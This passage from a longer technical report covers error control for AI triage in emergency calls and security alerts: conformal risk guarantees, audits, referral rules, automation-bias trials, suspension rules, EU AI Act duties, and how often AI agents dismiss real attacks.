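4. Pick the least cautious threshold at which the average loss, after a small correction, is no higher than the target.

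The condition in the last step is:

n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of cases, B is the largest possible loss for one case and α is the target. With losses of 0 and 1, this simplifies to (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose the fictional AI gives every call a risk score from 0 to 100, and the service wants to miss no more than 5% of critical calls.

| Score needed for the critical label | Calls labelled critical | Critical calls missed | Observed miss rate | Corrected rate |
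|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 430 | 30 | 15.0% | 15.42% |
| 40 | 600 | 20 | 10.0% | 10.45% |
| 30 | 950 | 10 | 5.0% | 5.47% |
| 29 | 1,000 | 9 | 4.5% | 4.98% |
| 20 | 1,500 | 5 | 2.5% | 2.99% |

A cutoff score of 30 meets the target on the observed miss rate but not on the corrected rate, so the service chooses 29. With this lower cutoff, it labels 1,000 calls critical instead of 430. The method limits misses, but the service must still decide whether it can handle the false alarms.

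The correction counts the next critical call as a miss when calculating the average. Suppose the service already knew how the AI would score that call, and set the threshold so that the AI missed at most 5% of all 201 critical calls. If the new call is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 201, so the chance that the AI misses it is at most 5%. The service doesn't know the score, so it assumes a miss. That assumption can only make the threshold more cautious, and the AI never misses more critical calls at a more cautious threshold, so the 5% limit still holds.

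The last step of that argument fails if the loss includes false alarms, because a more cautious threshold produces more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail almost completely. Their fix assigns each case the worst loss it would have at the current threshold or any more cautious one. Under the fictional loss matrix, every minor call would then have a loss of 2 units at every threshold, because the most cautious threshold labels them all critical. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with a less conservative one that adjusts the average loss instead of each case's loss. The second fix's guarantee holds only as samples become very large. A triage service would do better to use the original method to control misses and count false alarms separately.

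### A guarantee about the average

The 5% is an average over both new cases and possible sets of calibration cases, the labelled cases used to set the threshold, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies. If many services each calibrated the AI on their own 200 critical calls, their miss rates would average about 5%. But with finely graded scores, about 45% of the services would have a true miss rate above 5%, and one in 20 would have a rate above 7.7%, and no service would know whether it was one of them.

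This explains why the method seems to need so little data. It can meet a 1% target with 99 critical calls and no misses. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 calls with no misses. With 200 critical calls and a 5% limit, the conformal method allows 9 misses. A service that wanted 95% confidence could accept only 4, and would have to choose the threshold before looking at the results.

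Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, used a related method, Learn then Test, to get the stronger kind of guarantee. Their data set had 5,037 intensive care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, and 71% of the alarms were false. Their system keeps an alarm, silences it or defers it for review. They wanted 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the silenced alarms were real. On the data set's standard test split, the best version met that requirement and silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the real ones.

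Learn then Test needs a lot of labelled data because it checks each candidate setting separately, and the more settings it tries, the stricter each check has to be. With 885 candidates, chosen on one part of the data and checked on another, a setting passed in only 1 of 15 runs. When the software first picked a coarser list of candidates, one passed in 8 of the 15. Syed and Yasaei estimate that with all 885, every run would pass only with about 4,000 labelled alarms, and they had 1,555. The strictness seems necessary, because when they instead took the most permissive setting that met the 5% limit on the calibration alarms, it exceeded the limit on new alarms in two-thirds of runs.

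Researchers have applied conformal risk control itself to other medical tasks. *CARE* (2026), for example, uses it to limit invented statements in medical summaries. Most work on triage is still research on old records, and some of it shows that a valid guarantee can be useless. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the model's answers included the true outcome about 90% of the time, as intended. But 72.7% of the answers listed both possible outcomes, which leaves the decision to someone else.

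### Subgroups and changing callers

A rule can also meet its overall guarantee while failing many of the patients who most need review. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, using 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. They took a model from a group with a higher death rate and adjusted its scores to the new group. A conformal rule then decided whom to release without human review. The rule's answers included the true outcome for 91% of patients, just above the 90% target, but it released 39% of the patients who died.

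The average mostly reflected the survivors. When 22.8% of patients die, a rule can be right for 90% of patients overall but only 56% of those who die. The example above avoids this problem by calibrating only on critical calls.

Li and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for the patients who died. The share released fell to 1.7%, but 95.6% of all patients then went to human review. Most of the calibration samples had too few deaths. With n deaths and no misses, the corrected rate is still 1/(n + 1), so a 10% target requires at least nine deaths, and the samples contained about seven on average.

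Syed and Yasaei found that the overall error rate stayed within the 5% limit, but 7.5% of silenced alarms were real among patients with no usable pulse signal, compared with 2.9% among those with complete signals. The fictional service could calibrate separately for the 40 critical callers who speak little English. By the same arithmetic, a 5% target would require a threshold that misses no more than one of them. For a group with fewer than 19 critical calls, no threshold can qualify, and the service would have to send those callers to a person.

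All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. If only the proportion of critical calls changes, a threshold set using only critical calls still works. It stops working if the critical calls themselves change, for example because an epidemic brings more breathless patients, or if the vendor replaces the model. The service then has to calibrate again with new labelled calls, which take time to collect.

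### Finding misses in live use

Once the AI is in use, the service doesn't know which calls it has misclassified. Of the 6,985 calls that the fictional AI labels minor, 5 are critical. Suppose the service audits 500 of the 6,985 at random. The audit has about a 93% chance of missing any given critical call, so the chance of missing all five is 0.93^5, or about 70%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, auditors would have to review about 3,150 calls, or 45% of those labeled minor.

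An audit that finds no critical calls in a sample of 500 is also weak reassurance, because that result is compatible with as many as 40 among the 6,985, eight times the real number. The audit would still find about 13 of the urgent calls labelled minor, enough for a rough estimate of that more common error's rate.

Linking calls to hospital and death records lets the service check every caller. Suppose 140 of the callers labelled minor enter hospital or die within three days, including four of the five who were critical. Reviewers who read those 140 records would find four misses with less than a third of the work of the 500-call audit. A search like this would probably have found Pamela Hogan's calls in Seattle.

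Using outcomes as the reference standard has weaknesses. It misses a critical caller who got to a doctor some other way and recovered, and it includes someone admitted for an unrelated fall. Records also arrive late, and a caller who gave a wrong name or went to a hospital in another county may never be matched to one.

Targeted sampling is an alternative that requires fewer reviews. The service audits a larger share of the riskiest calls, then adjusts its error estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose four of the five critical calls are among the 700 minor calls with the highest risk scores. If auditors use the same 500 reviews to check 400 of those 700 calls and 100 of the other 6,285, the chance of missing all five critical calls falls from about 70% to 3%.

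Estimating the total requires weighting each audited call by the number of calls it represents. That weight is 700/400 = 1.75 in the high-risk group and about 63 in the rest. If auditors find two critical calls in the high-risk group and none elsewhere, the estimate is 3.5. Without weighting, scaling up 2 in 500 would give 28. Weilnhammer and colleagues used the same kind of weighting when two clinicians checked a sample of chatbot advice that deliberately over-represented the rarer answers.

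The corrected estimate can change widely because of a single case: one critical call among the 100 low-risk audits would add 63 to it. Targeting also fails if the AI is confident about its worst mistakes, and in the psychiatric test, the chatbots rated their confidence as high for all 23 missed emergencies. A service should target calls using information the AI didn't produce, such as a second call from the same number or a later visit to an emergency department, and keep some of the audit fully random.

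Drift alarms are the fastest option. They detect gradual or sudden changes in the callers or in how the AI labels them. The service tracks figures available immediately, such as the share of calls labelled critical, and investigates when they move outside their normal range. With 1,000 calls a week, the fictional AI would label about 43 critical, and if nothing had changed, most weeks would fall between 30 and 56. An alarm would quickly catch a faulty change of instructions like the one that made Gemini-3-Flash put 93% of patients at level 1.

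Monitoring the weekly number of critical labels would not catch a rise in misses. If the AI began to miss 30% of critical calls instead of 15%, that number would fall from 43 to 40, well within the normal range. The service can also rerun a fixed set of labelled emergencies after every update and compare the answers. This can detect changes in the AI, but not in the callers.

Linking records is the best of these methods for finding rare misses, because it covers every call and doesn't depend on the AI's own scores. Drift alarms and reruns are also worth using because they can reveal a problem within a week, while hospital records may take months. Whether an alarm should lead to suspending the AI depends partly on who could take over its work.

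### From a limit on errors to a limit on harm

A service that knows the highest plausible miss rate can turn it into a limit on harm. It assumes that every miss does as much harm as the worst entry in the loss matrix:

harm ≤ number of critical calls × upper bound on the miss rate × worst entry

For the fictional service, the limit is 200 × 20% × 100 = 4,000 units, four times the 1,000 units from the misses in the test. Part of the gap comes from using 20% instead of the observed 15%. Most of it comes from using the worst entry for every miss, because 25 of the 30 missed callers got the urgent response and counted for 20 units each instead of 100.

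The limit becomes looser still if it covers every kind of error. The AI mislabels 1,590 calls, and counting each at 100 units gives a limit of 159,000 units. The real total is 4,260, because only 5 of the errors are of the worst kind and most are minor calls labelled urgent, which count as 1 unit each.

The service can get a lower limit by bounding each kind of miss separately. To keep 95% confidence overall, it calculates each of the two bounds at 97.5%. The upper bounds are then 17.9% of critical calls labelled urgent and 5.7% labelled minor, for a total of about 1,860 units. This is less than half the first limit, but it requires a test that records which label each missed call received.

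Conformal risk control can also limit harm directly. Each critical call then has a loss of 0, 20 or 100 units, which still never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. At the AI's current setting, the corrected average is (1,000 + 100)/201, or about 5.5 units per critical call. The total for 200 calls is about 1,100 units, much closer to the observed 1,000, but the method limits only the average harm.

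The crude limit is useful when the worst entry is small. If an AI sorts parking complaints and its worst mistake wastes an officer's afternoon, a service can accept a high error rate without studying the errors further. For critical calls, the limit depends on the worst entry, and the value of 100 used here is only illustrative. If the true value is 1,000, the limit rises from 4,000 to 40,000, and testing the classifier would not reveal the difference.

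## When a person should take over

A service can use testing to estimate how often its AI will miss an emergency, but not to predict which callers it will miss. It can still pass doubtful calls to a person. This is a form of escalation, which means passing a case, or a decision about the whole system, to someone with more information or authority.

### A rule for uncertain cases

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) examines when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should decline to answer. Chow's rule is to decline whenever the expected loss from the machine's best guess is greater than the loss from declining. Triage can use the same rule, with a different loss for each kind of error.

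Suppose the fictional ambulance service counts a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 10. A clinician's review costs 0.3 units, which covers the clinician's time and a short delay for the caller. Assume for now that the clinician is always right. If the AI gives a call a probability p of being an emergency, the expected costs are:

- 10p for holding back the urgent response
- 1 − p for sending it
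- 0.3 for asking the clinician

Asking a person has a lower expected loss than holding back when 10p is above 0.3, or p is above 0.03. It has a lower expected loss than sending the urgent response when 1 − p is above 0.3, or p is below 0.70. The service should therefore refer calls to a person when p is between 0.03 and 0.70. Below that range it should hold back, and above it the service should send the ambulance without waiting for a person to review the call.

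The range is wide because the loss from a review is small compared with the loss from either mistake. If a review carried a loss of 0.9 units, the range would run only from 9% to 10%. That range includes 9.1%, the decision threshold the service would use without reviewers.

Clinicians make mistakes. If they miss 20% of the emergencies they review, each review has an extra expected loss of 0.2 × 10p = 2p, for a total of 0.3 + 2p. Asking a clinician is then better than holding back when 10p is above 0.3 + 2p, and better than the urgent response when 1 − p is above 0.3 + 2p. The range of p where asking is the best option shrinks to about 0.04 to 0.23.

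| Probability of an emergency | Hold back | Urgent response | Perfect review | Review that misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **0.20** | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | **0.30** | 0.50 |
| 40% | 4.00 | 0.60 | **0.30** | 1.10 |
| 80% | 8.00 | **0.20** | 0.30 | 1.90 |

Bold marks the option with the lowest expected loss if reviews are perfect. With fallible reviewers, the best option changes only in the 40% row, where it becomes the urgent response. A caller with a 40% chance of an emergency should get an ambulance without a review, because a clinician who misses one emergency in five would leave too many callers without an ambulance they need.

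If the reviewers also sent an urgent response to 10% of the callers who didn't need one, the range would be about 0.05 to 0.21. If they missed two-thirds of emergencies, no call would be worth referring. The service should measure these error rates on referred calls, because a clinician who does well on ordinary calls may do much worse on those that were hard for the AI to classify.

### More referrals than reviewers

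Suppose 60 calls an hour in a large city fall within the referral range, and four clinicians can each review 12 an hour. Together they review 48, so the queue grows by 12 calls every hour. After three hours, 36 callers are waiting and a new caller will wait 45 minutes. The penalty of 0.3 units was based on a short delay, so it no longer applies.

The service would do better to narrow the range of probabilities it refers for review than to let the queue grow. A review is most useful near the 9.1% threshold, where holding back and sending an ambulance have about the same expected loss. A perfect review saves 0.6 units there, but only 0.1 when the chance of an emergency is 4% or 60%. The service can raise the penalty for a review in the formula until the number of referrals matches what the clinicians can handle. With a penalty of 0.6 units, the range for perfect reviewers runs from 0.06 to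 0.40. Calls that drop out of the range get the response they would have had without a reviewer, which is the urgent one if the probability of an emergency is above 9.1%.

A service that refers its highest-probability calls first would waste its clinicians on callers who should already have an ambulance on the way.

Each referred call also needs a response while it waits. For example, if no clinician has picked it up within two minutes, software could apply the 9.1% threshold and send an ambulance to any caller above it. Without a rule like this, "awaiting review" becomes an extra category with the slowest response, which nobody chose for those callers.

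### Confident mistakes

The referral rule depends on the AI's own probability estimate. If a caller having a heart attack mentions only a sore shoulder, and the AI estimates a 1% chance of an emergency, no clinician will see the call. Lowering the bottom of the referral range to 1% would catch this call, but would also refer a large share of the minor ones.

Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system whose main result covered only cases where the AI's confidence passed a set threshold. This filter removed 82.1% of the diagnoses later judged unrelated to the true diagnosis, so nearly 18% still passed as confident answers. It also excluded many good diagnoses, since the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 87.0% of the excluded cases, compared with 96.3% of the rest.

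In the simulated headache consultations that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, the models' confidence stayed high as the patients' histories got shorter, and their lists of possible diagnoses didn't get longer. A confidence filter is therefore least reliable for callers who leave out the most important symptom. It still catches most of the bad answers with little effort, but the service also needs other criteria for bringing in a person.

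### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The referral rule treats the reviewers' miss rate as known, but trials of people working with AI advice suggest that the advice can change it.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test at Copenhagen's emergency medical service between September 2018 and December 2019. A model analyzed call audio and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, software randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once.

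Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests with the alerts (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without them (90.5%), a difference that chance could easily explain. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. They gave resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of the calls with alerts and 61.9% of those without.

The model itself recognised 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had acted on every alert.

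The dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, because about four in five alerts were false. Acting on every alert would have sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Many cities would accept that trade for a cardiac arrest, and it would have raised the total number of ambulances sent by only 2.7%. But an individual dispatcher sees a string of false alerts and may go months without handling an arrest that only the model detected.

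The trial also had little room to show an improvement. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a 10-point improvement, based on the gap between the model and dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have improved on that by less than 10 points. They recognised so many because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, and most of those are easy for dispatchers too. The published counts are compatible with an effect anywhere from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts may have helped somewhat.

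A later paper, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that the tool gave no explanation for its predictions. An alert that displayed the caller's words about gasping or blue lips would have given the dispatcher something to check. We can't tell from the trial whether that would have changed anyone's decision. Michael Sayre, who co-wrote the trial report, is the Seattle medical director who later credited AI prompts with a rise in transfers to the city's nurse line.

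The Copenhagen model is long out of date, but a randomised trial of a much newer kind of AI found a similar gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), physicians who could consult a language model did not reason significantly better than those with only conventional resources, while the model on its own scored higher than both groups.

### Nurses with AI advice

Taylor and colleagues (2025, NEJM AI) compared emergency department care before and after triage nurses began using an AI decision-support tool. This kind of comparison shows how nurses and the tool perform together in ordinary work, which a hospital needs to know before buying one. But it can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of changes in staffing, training or patient numbers over the same period.

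*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the economics of one such tool, TriageGO, at several American sites. Levin and Steinhart, who also worked on the earlier study, are employees of Danaher, so a randomised trial by an independent team would be more persuasive.

Researchers can put known errors into the advice to find out what nurses do when it is wrong. A department's averages wouldn't show this, even if they clearly improved.

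### Physicians shown wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested for it in 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

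| Advice | Diagnostic reasoning score | Correct leading diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Wrong in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Adjusted difference | −14.0 points | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the raw gap of 14.4 points in leading diagnoses would be about 29 points in those cases.

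The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of right advice rather than harm from wrong advice. If physicians working alone would also have scored about 76%, the wrong advice did no harm on average. The trial does show that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, despite a 20-hour course and the freedom to ignore the AI. The error rate of one case in two is also artificial. Physicians who see errors that often may become suspicious, while those who see one a month may stop checking.

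Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of a language model advising clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The model's advice included something harmful in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found that no patient suffered as a result.

A review is much less useful than assumed in the referral rule if the reviewer follows bad advice that often. If clinicians missed 59% of the emergencies referred to them, the range worth referring would shrink to about 0.07 to 0.10.

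People can ignore good advice, as in Copenhagen, and accept bad advice, as in Kenya. Telling staff to trust the AI more would reduce the first error but increase the second, and telling them to trust it less would do the reverse. A more promising approach is to have the reviewer question the caller and record a category before seeing the AI's. If the two categories differ, the case deserves a closer look. This takes longer than approving a label, so the service should allow for the extra time when planning reviews.

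### Triggers that don't depend on the AI's confidence

Some events should send a call to a person, whatever probability the AI gave it. These events either bring new information or show that the chosen response isn't working. The table gives one possible set of rules for an ambulance service.

| Trigger | Who is told | Response meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The patient or someone else calls again | The clinician in charge of waiting patients | The patient keeps their place, and the caller stays on the line for new questions |
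| The caller reports a new symptom | The dispatcher, who classifies the call again, and the clinician if the category changes | The response for the new symptom, if it is more urgent than the current one |
| The response misses its time limit | The shift supervisor, who can move vehicles, and the clinician, who rings the patient | The next more urgent response |
| Two sources disagree | A clinician who hasn't seen either category | The more urgent of the two responses |
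| The case fits no category | The clinician on duty, and later the medical director | The urgent response, until the clinician decides otherwise |

In every row, the patient keeps at least the response they already had. If a trigger cancelled the first ambulance while someone reconsidered the case, people would lose help because they reported getting worse.

Pamela Hogan's evening in Seattle would have set off the triggers for a repeat call, a new symptom and a missed time limit. The time limit is the most dependable because software can monitor it, while the other two require the patient to be able to phone.

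A repeat call should lead to new questions rather than an automatic upgrade. If calling twice always brought a faster ambulance, callers would learn to do it, and patients too ill or too polite to call again would wait longer.

Reviewing callers who ring back need not be a large burden. Suppose 5% of the fictional service's 6,985 callers labelled minor ring back, about 350 people. At 0.3 units each, their reviews add 105 units to the total loss. If finding an urgent caller in time prevents 8 of the 10 units of harm in the loss matrix, the reviews prevent more loss than they add once they find 14 of the 180 urgent callers labelled minor. That seems achievable, because people who are getting worse have more reason to ring back than those who are recovering.

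Disagreement is useful only between sources that can make different mistakes, so comparing two copies of one model doesn't help. Useful examples are an AI and a dispatcher who disagree, two witnesses who describe the same crash differently, or a caller who sounds calm while a home monitor shows a dangerously low oxygen level.

The AI can use the last trigger only if it can answer "none of these". If the list has no category for diving accidents, a classifier that must choose from it will label a diver who has joint pain after surfacing as a case of back pain or a fall. The clinician can deal with that patient, but the medical director also needs to hear about the case, because the next diver will be misclassified too unless the list gets a new category.

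### Findings that should suspend the AI

Repeated failures require a decision about the whole system. A single missed emergency usually doesn't, if it is the kind of miss the service expected when it approved the AI. The fictional AI misses 30 critical calls in every 10,000 calls. A service that handled 1,000 calls a week and suspended the AI after each miss would suspend it about three times a week.

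Four findings do justify an immediate suspension, at least for the affected calls:

- **A miss that will recur.** Staff rerun a missed call with small changes and the AI misses most of the versions, which suggests that it fails on this kind of emergency in general.
- **A bad update.** After the vendor changes the model, it gives less urgent labels to emergencies in the service's fixed test set that it used to recognise.
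- **A broken input.** The audio or the translation fails, so the AI is classifying calls from fragments.
- **Lost measurement.** The hospital records that the service uses to find misses stop arriving, and nobody can say when they will resume.

A gradual rise in misses is harder to judge. Suppose the service checks critical calls against hospital records in batches of 40, about two weeks' worth. An AI that still misses 15% will miss six per batch on average, but some batches will be worse by chance, so the service has to decide in advance how many misses are too many.

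| Misses in a batch of 40 that trigger suspension | How often a needless suspension occurs if the AI still misses 15% | Chance that a batch triggers suspension if the AI now misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every 7 months | 80% |
| 11 | Every 15 months | 69% |
| 12 | Every 3 years | 56% |

Choosing the limit is like setting the decision threshold for a single call. A late suspension leaves patients without the help they need, while an unnecessary one wastes staff time, so the service shouldn't wait until it is nearly certain that the AI has got worse. How early it should act depends on what replaces the AI. If experienced dispatchers can take over within the hour, a limit of 10 is reasonable. If a suspension would leave callers on hold, the service may have to accept 12 and should fix its staff shortage.

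### Who may switch it off

A shift supervisor should be able to suspend the AI at any hour without asking the vendor or a manager. Supervisors are the first to hear that something is wrong, and a fault that starts on Friday night could affect hundreds of callers by Monday. They also need to know that suspending it in good faith won't count against them, even if the AI turns out to be working properly.

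Restarting the AI should be harder than turning it off. The medical director should decide whether to restart it after staff have found the cause of the errors and retested the AI on the cases it got wrong. If the director chose the system in the first place, someone with no stake in that choice should also review the evidence. The vendor should supply information and repairs but have no vote, because it loses money while its product is off.

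### What staff fall back on

When an AI only gives advice, staff can carry on without it. The Copenhagen model processed 74.7% of the 226,130 calls that arrived during the trial, because it was often out of service. Dispatchers answered the other calls in the usual way.

A service that lets an AI handle minor calls alone needs enough staff to answer those calls if people have to take over. In the fictional service, the AI labels about 700 calls a week minor. If each call took five minutes, dispatchers would need about 58 extra hours a week, and many of the calls would come at the busiest times. The service could arrange for a neighbouring centre to take some of them, or keep a list of trained staff willing to come in at short notice.

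The service can often limit the suspension rather than stop using the AI entirely. If the AI fails on breathless children, the service can send every call about a child to a dispatcher and let the AI continue with the rest. After a bad update, it can go back to the previous version if the vendor still provides it. The service needs to prepare both options in advance so that staff don't have to write routing rules or negotiate with the vendor while calls are waiting.

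Staff also need to stay able to classify calls themselves. Dispatchers who have spent two years approving an AI's labels may be slow without them, and those hired since the AI arrived may never have worked without it. Regular shifts with the AI switched off would keep up their skills and give the service current figures on how well people do alone. The service also has to keep the written script up to date, including any categories added since the AI arrived.

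### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these precautions. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify as high-risk an assistant that listens to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call taker judge severity, a description that would fit the Copenhagen alerts. They also include a tool that only flags which waiting call to answer first, and a chatbot that sorts messages to a mental health crisis service. Software that transcribes calls and picks out keywords is outside the category, as long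 as it doesn't evaluate or classify the calls. The guidelines have no timetable for adoption, and even the final version won't be binding, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

The EU AI Act places duties on the makers of high-risk AI and the organisations that use it. Makers must manage the system's risks, document how it works, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Under Article 14, they must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

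Under Article 26, hospitals and emergency services that use these systems must follow the maker's instructions, monitor how the AI performs and keep its logs for at least six months (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). They must also inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions, and public authorities must register their use of the system. The people overseeing the AI must have the "necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). A dispatcher who can see that the AI is failing but isn't allowed to depart from its labels would lack that authority.

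The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an organisation must suspend a high-risk system if using it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must also tell the maker, the distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and report serious incidents. These duties don't set a maximum miss rate or a number of reviewers, so each service has to choose its own triggers for suspension.

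None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| System | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for emergency calls, dispatch or patient triage, listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are high-risk under EU product law (Annex I), including some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
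| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

Some triage systems will fall under the second date. The Commission's examples of Annex III triage are tools that set priorities "without performing clinical assessment", so software that estimates a patient's medical risk may count as a medical device instead. Under the last row, a private hospital that buys a triage system before the duties start could use it indefinitely without meeting them, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

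Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI had been published by then, on how makers should manage quality. A service that buys an AI in the meantime can write the same duties into its contract, including the right to switch the system off without penalty and to see every change before it goes live.

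## Whether the medical lessons hold for security alerts, weapon detection and threatening messages

Security teams, schools and AI companies also use fixed response protocols. They could borrow the methods that hospitals and ambulance services use to measure and limit triage errors. The argument for doing so has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The categories follow a single order of urgency.
2. An excessive response mainly costs resources.
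3. Cases don't try to deceive the classifier.
4. Someone soon sees the case again.
5. The true category usually becomes known.
6. So the methods that work for medical triage will work in the new field.

Each premise supports particular methods. The terms under-triage and over-triage make sense only if the categories have an order. A low decision threshold is safe if a false alarm causes little more than a wasted trip. A limit on the error rate, calculated from past cases, applies to future cases only if nobody changes their behaviour to manipulate the classifier. Errors are corrected quickly if someone sees the case again, and researchers can count them only if they learn the true category.

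Even medicine meets these premises only roughly. Pamela Hogan, for example, waited ten hours without anyone seeing her. A field that fails one premise can still use the methods that don't depend on that premise, so each premise needs a separate test.

| Premise | Security alerts | Weapon detection | Threatening messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories have one order | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Excess mainly costs resources | For investigation, not for shutdowns | No | No |
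| No deception | No | Partly | Partly |
| Someone soon sees the case again | Not after a dismissal | Yes, but perhaps an armed officer | Not reliably after a ban |
| The truth becomes known | Rarely for dismissed alerts | For alerts, not for missed guns | Rarely |

### How an AI verdict controls a security playbook

A company's security software raises an alert when activity on its network matches a suspicious pattern. Analysts in a security operations centre triage the alerts, most of which are harmless. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases*, a guide to Google's security software, explains how an AI agent can do some of this work and how its verdict can start, pause or close a playbook.

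A playbook can immediately cut the computer off from the network or suspend the user's account if the AI's verdict is "malicious", and flag the case for review if the verdict is only "suspicious". It can also pause until an analyst answers a question or approves a drastic step. It can close alerts that look harmless, so an analyst may never read them.

In one of Google's examples, an analyst opens a critical alert that the AI has classified as real with high confidence. The playbook's step to isolate the computer is "now pending approval or completed". If it is pending, a wrong verdict wastes a few minutes of the analyst's time, but if it is complete, a hospital ward may already have lost access to its records.

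The guide gives a typical limit of about 10 AI investigations an hour for each customer, and people have to triage the remaining alerts. A large security centre can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, so the AI would investigate only a small share of them, and choosing which ones is already triage.

Google Cloud's *Create a fallback playbook* recommends giving a general playbook the lowest priority, so that it runs only on alerts that match no specific playbook. The general playbook marks the case for review, checks the addresses and files involved against threat databases, looks for similar cases and raises the case's priority if anything looks dangerous. An analyst is then asked to decide whether the threat is real.

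Google advises against any automatic containment in this playbook. An ambulance service needs nearly the opposite rule, sending the urgent response until a clinician decides otherwise. Google's rule suits a field where the drastic response can itself do serious damage. However, a new kind of attack can continue while the alert waits for an analyst. Google's example sets no time limit for the analyst's answer, so a company that copies it should add one.

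Google also recommends that staff regularly review the alerts that reached the fallback playbook and write new playbooks for the common ones. This matches good practice in medicine.

### How often AI dismisses real attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI triage without relying on a vendor's figures, although Kantchelian works at Google. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack, which had caused 225 of the 1,247 alerts. For each alert, the AI could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss it or pass it to an analyst.

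In a comparison of five common ways of organising the AI's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

Many of the misses followed a search that found nothing. With one method, the AI dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the AI searched in the wrong place. A dispatcher makes the same mistake by assuming a caller has no chest pain because nobody has mentioned any.

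Asking the AI to review its own decisions led to more errors. In one version, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and it made 74 of those 95 changes without any new record. This agrees with the medical lesson that a second check needs new information.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system of three AI agents. The first gathers evidence and proposes a decision. The second looks for faults in the proposal and sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. The third makes the decision or asks for more evidence, and it requires a more complete investigation to dismiss an alert than the five earlier methods did. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other methods passed 8.5% to 14.0%.

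The 3.1% is weaker evidence than it seems because the test covered little beyond one kind of activity. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones in the sample. A single instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have missed only 5 attack alerts, or 2.2%, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known in advance that this instruction would work, and it would probably fail on another network.

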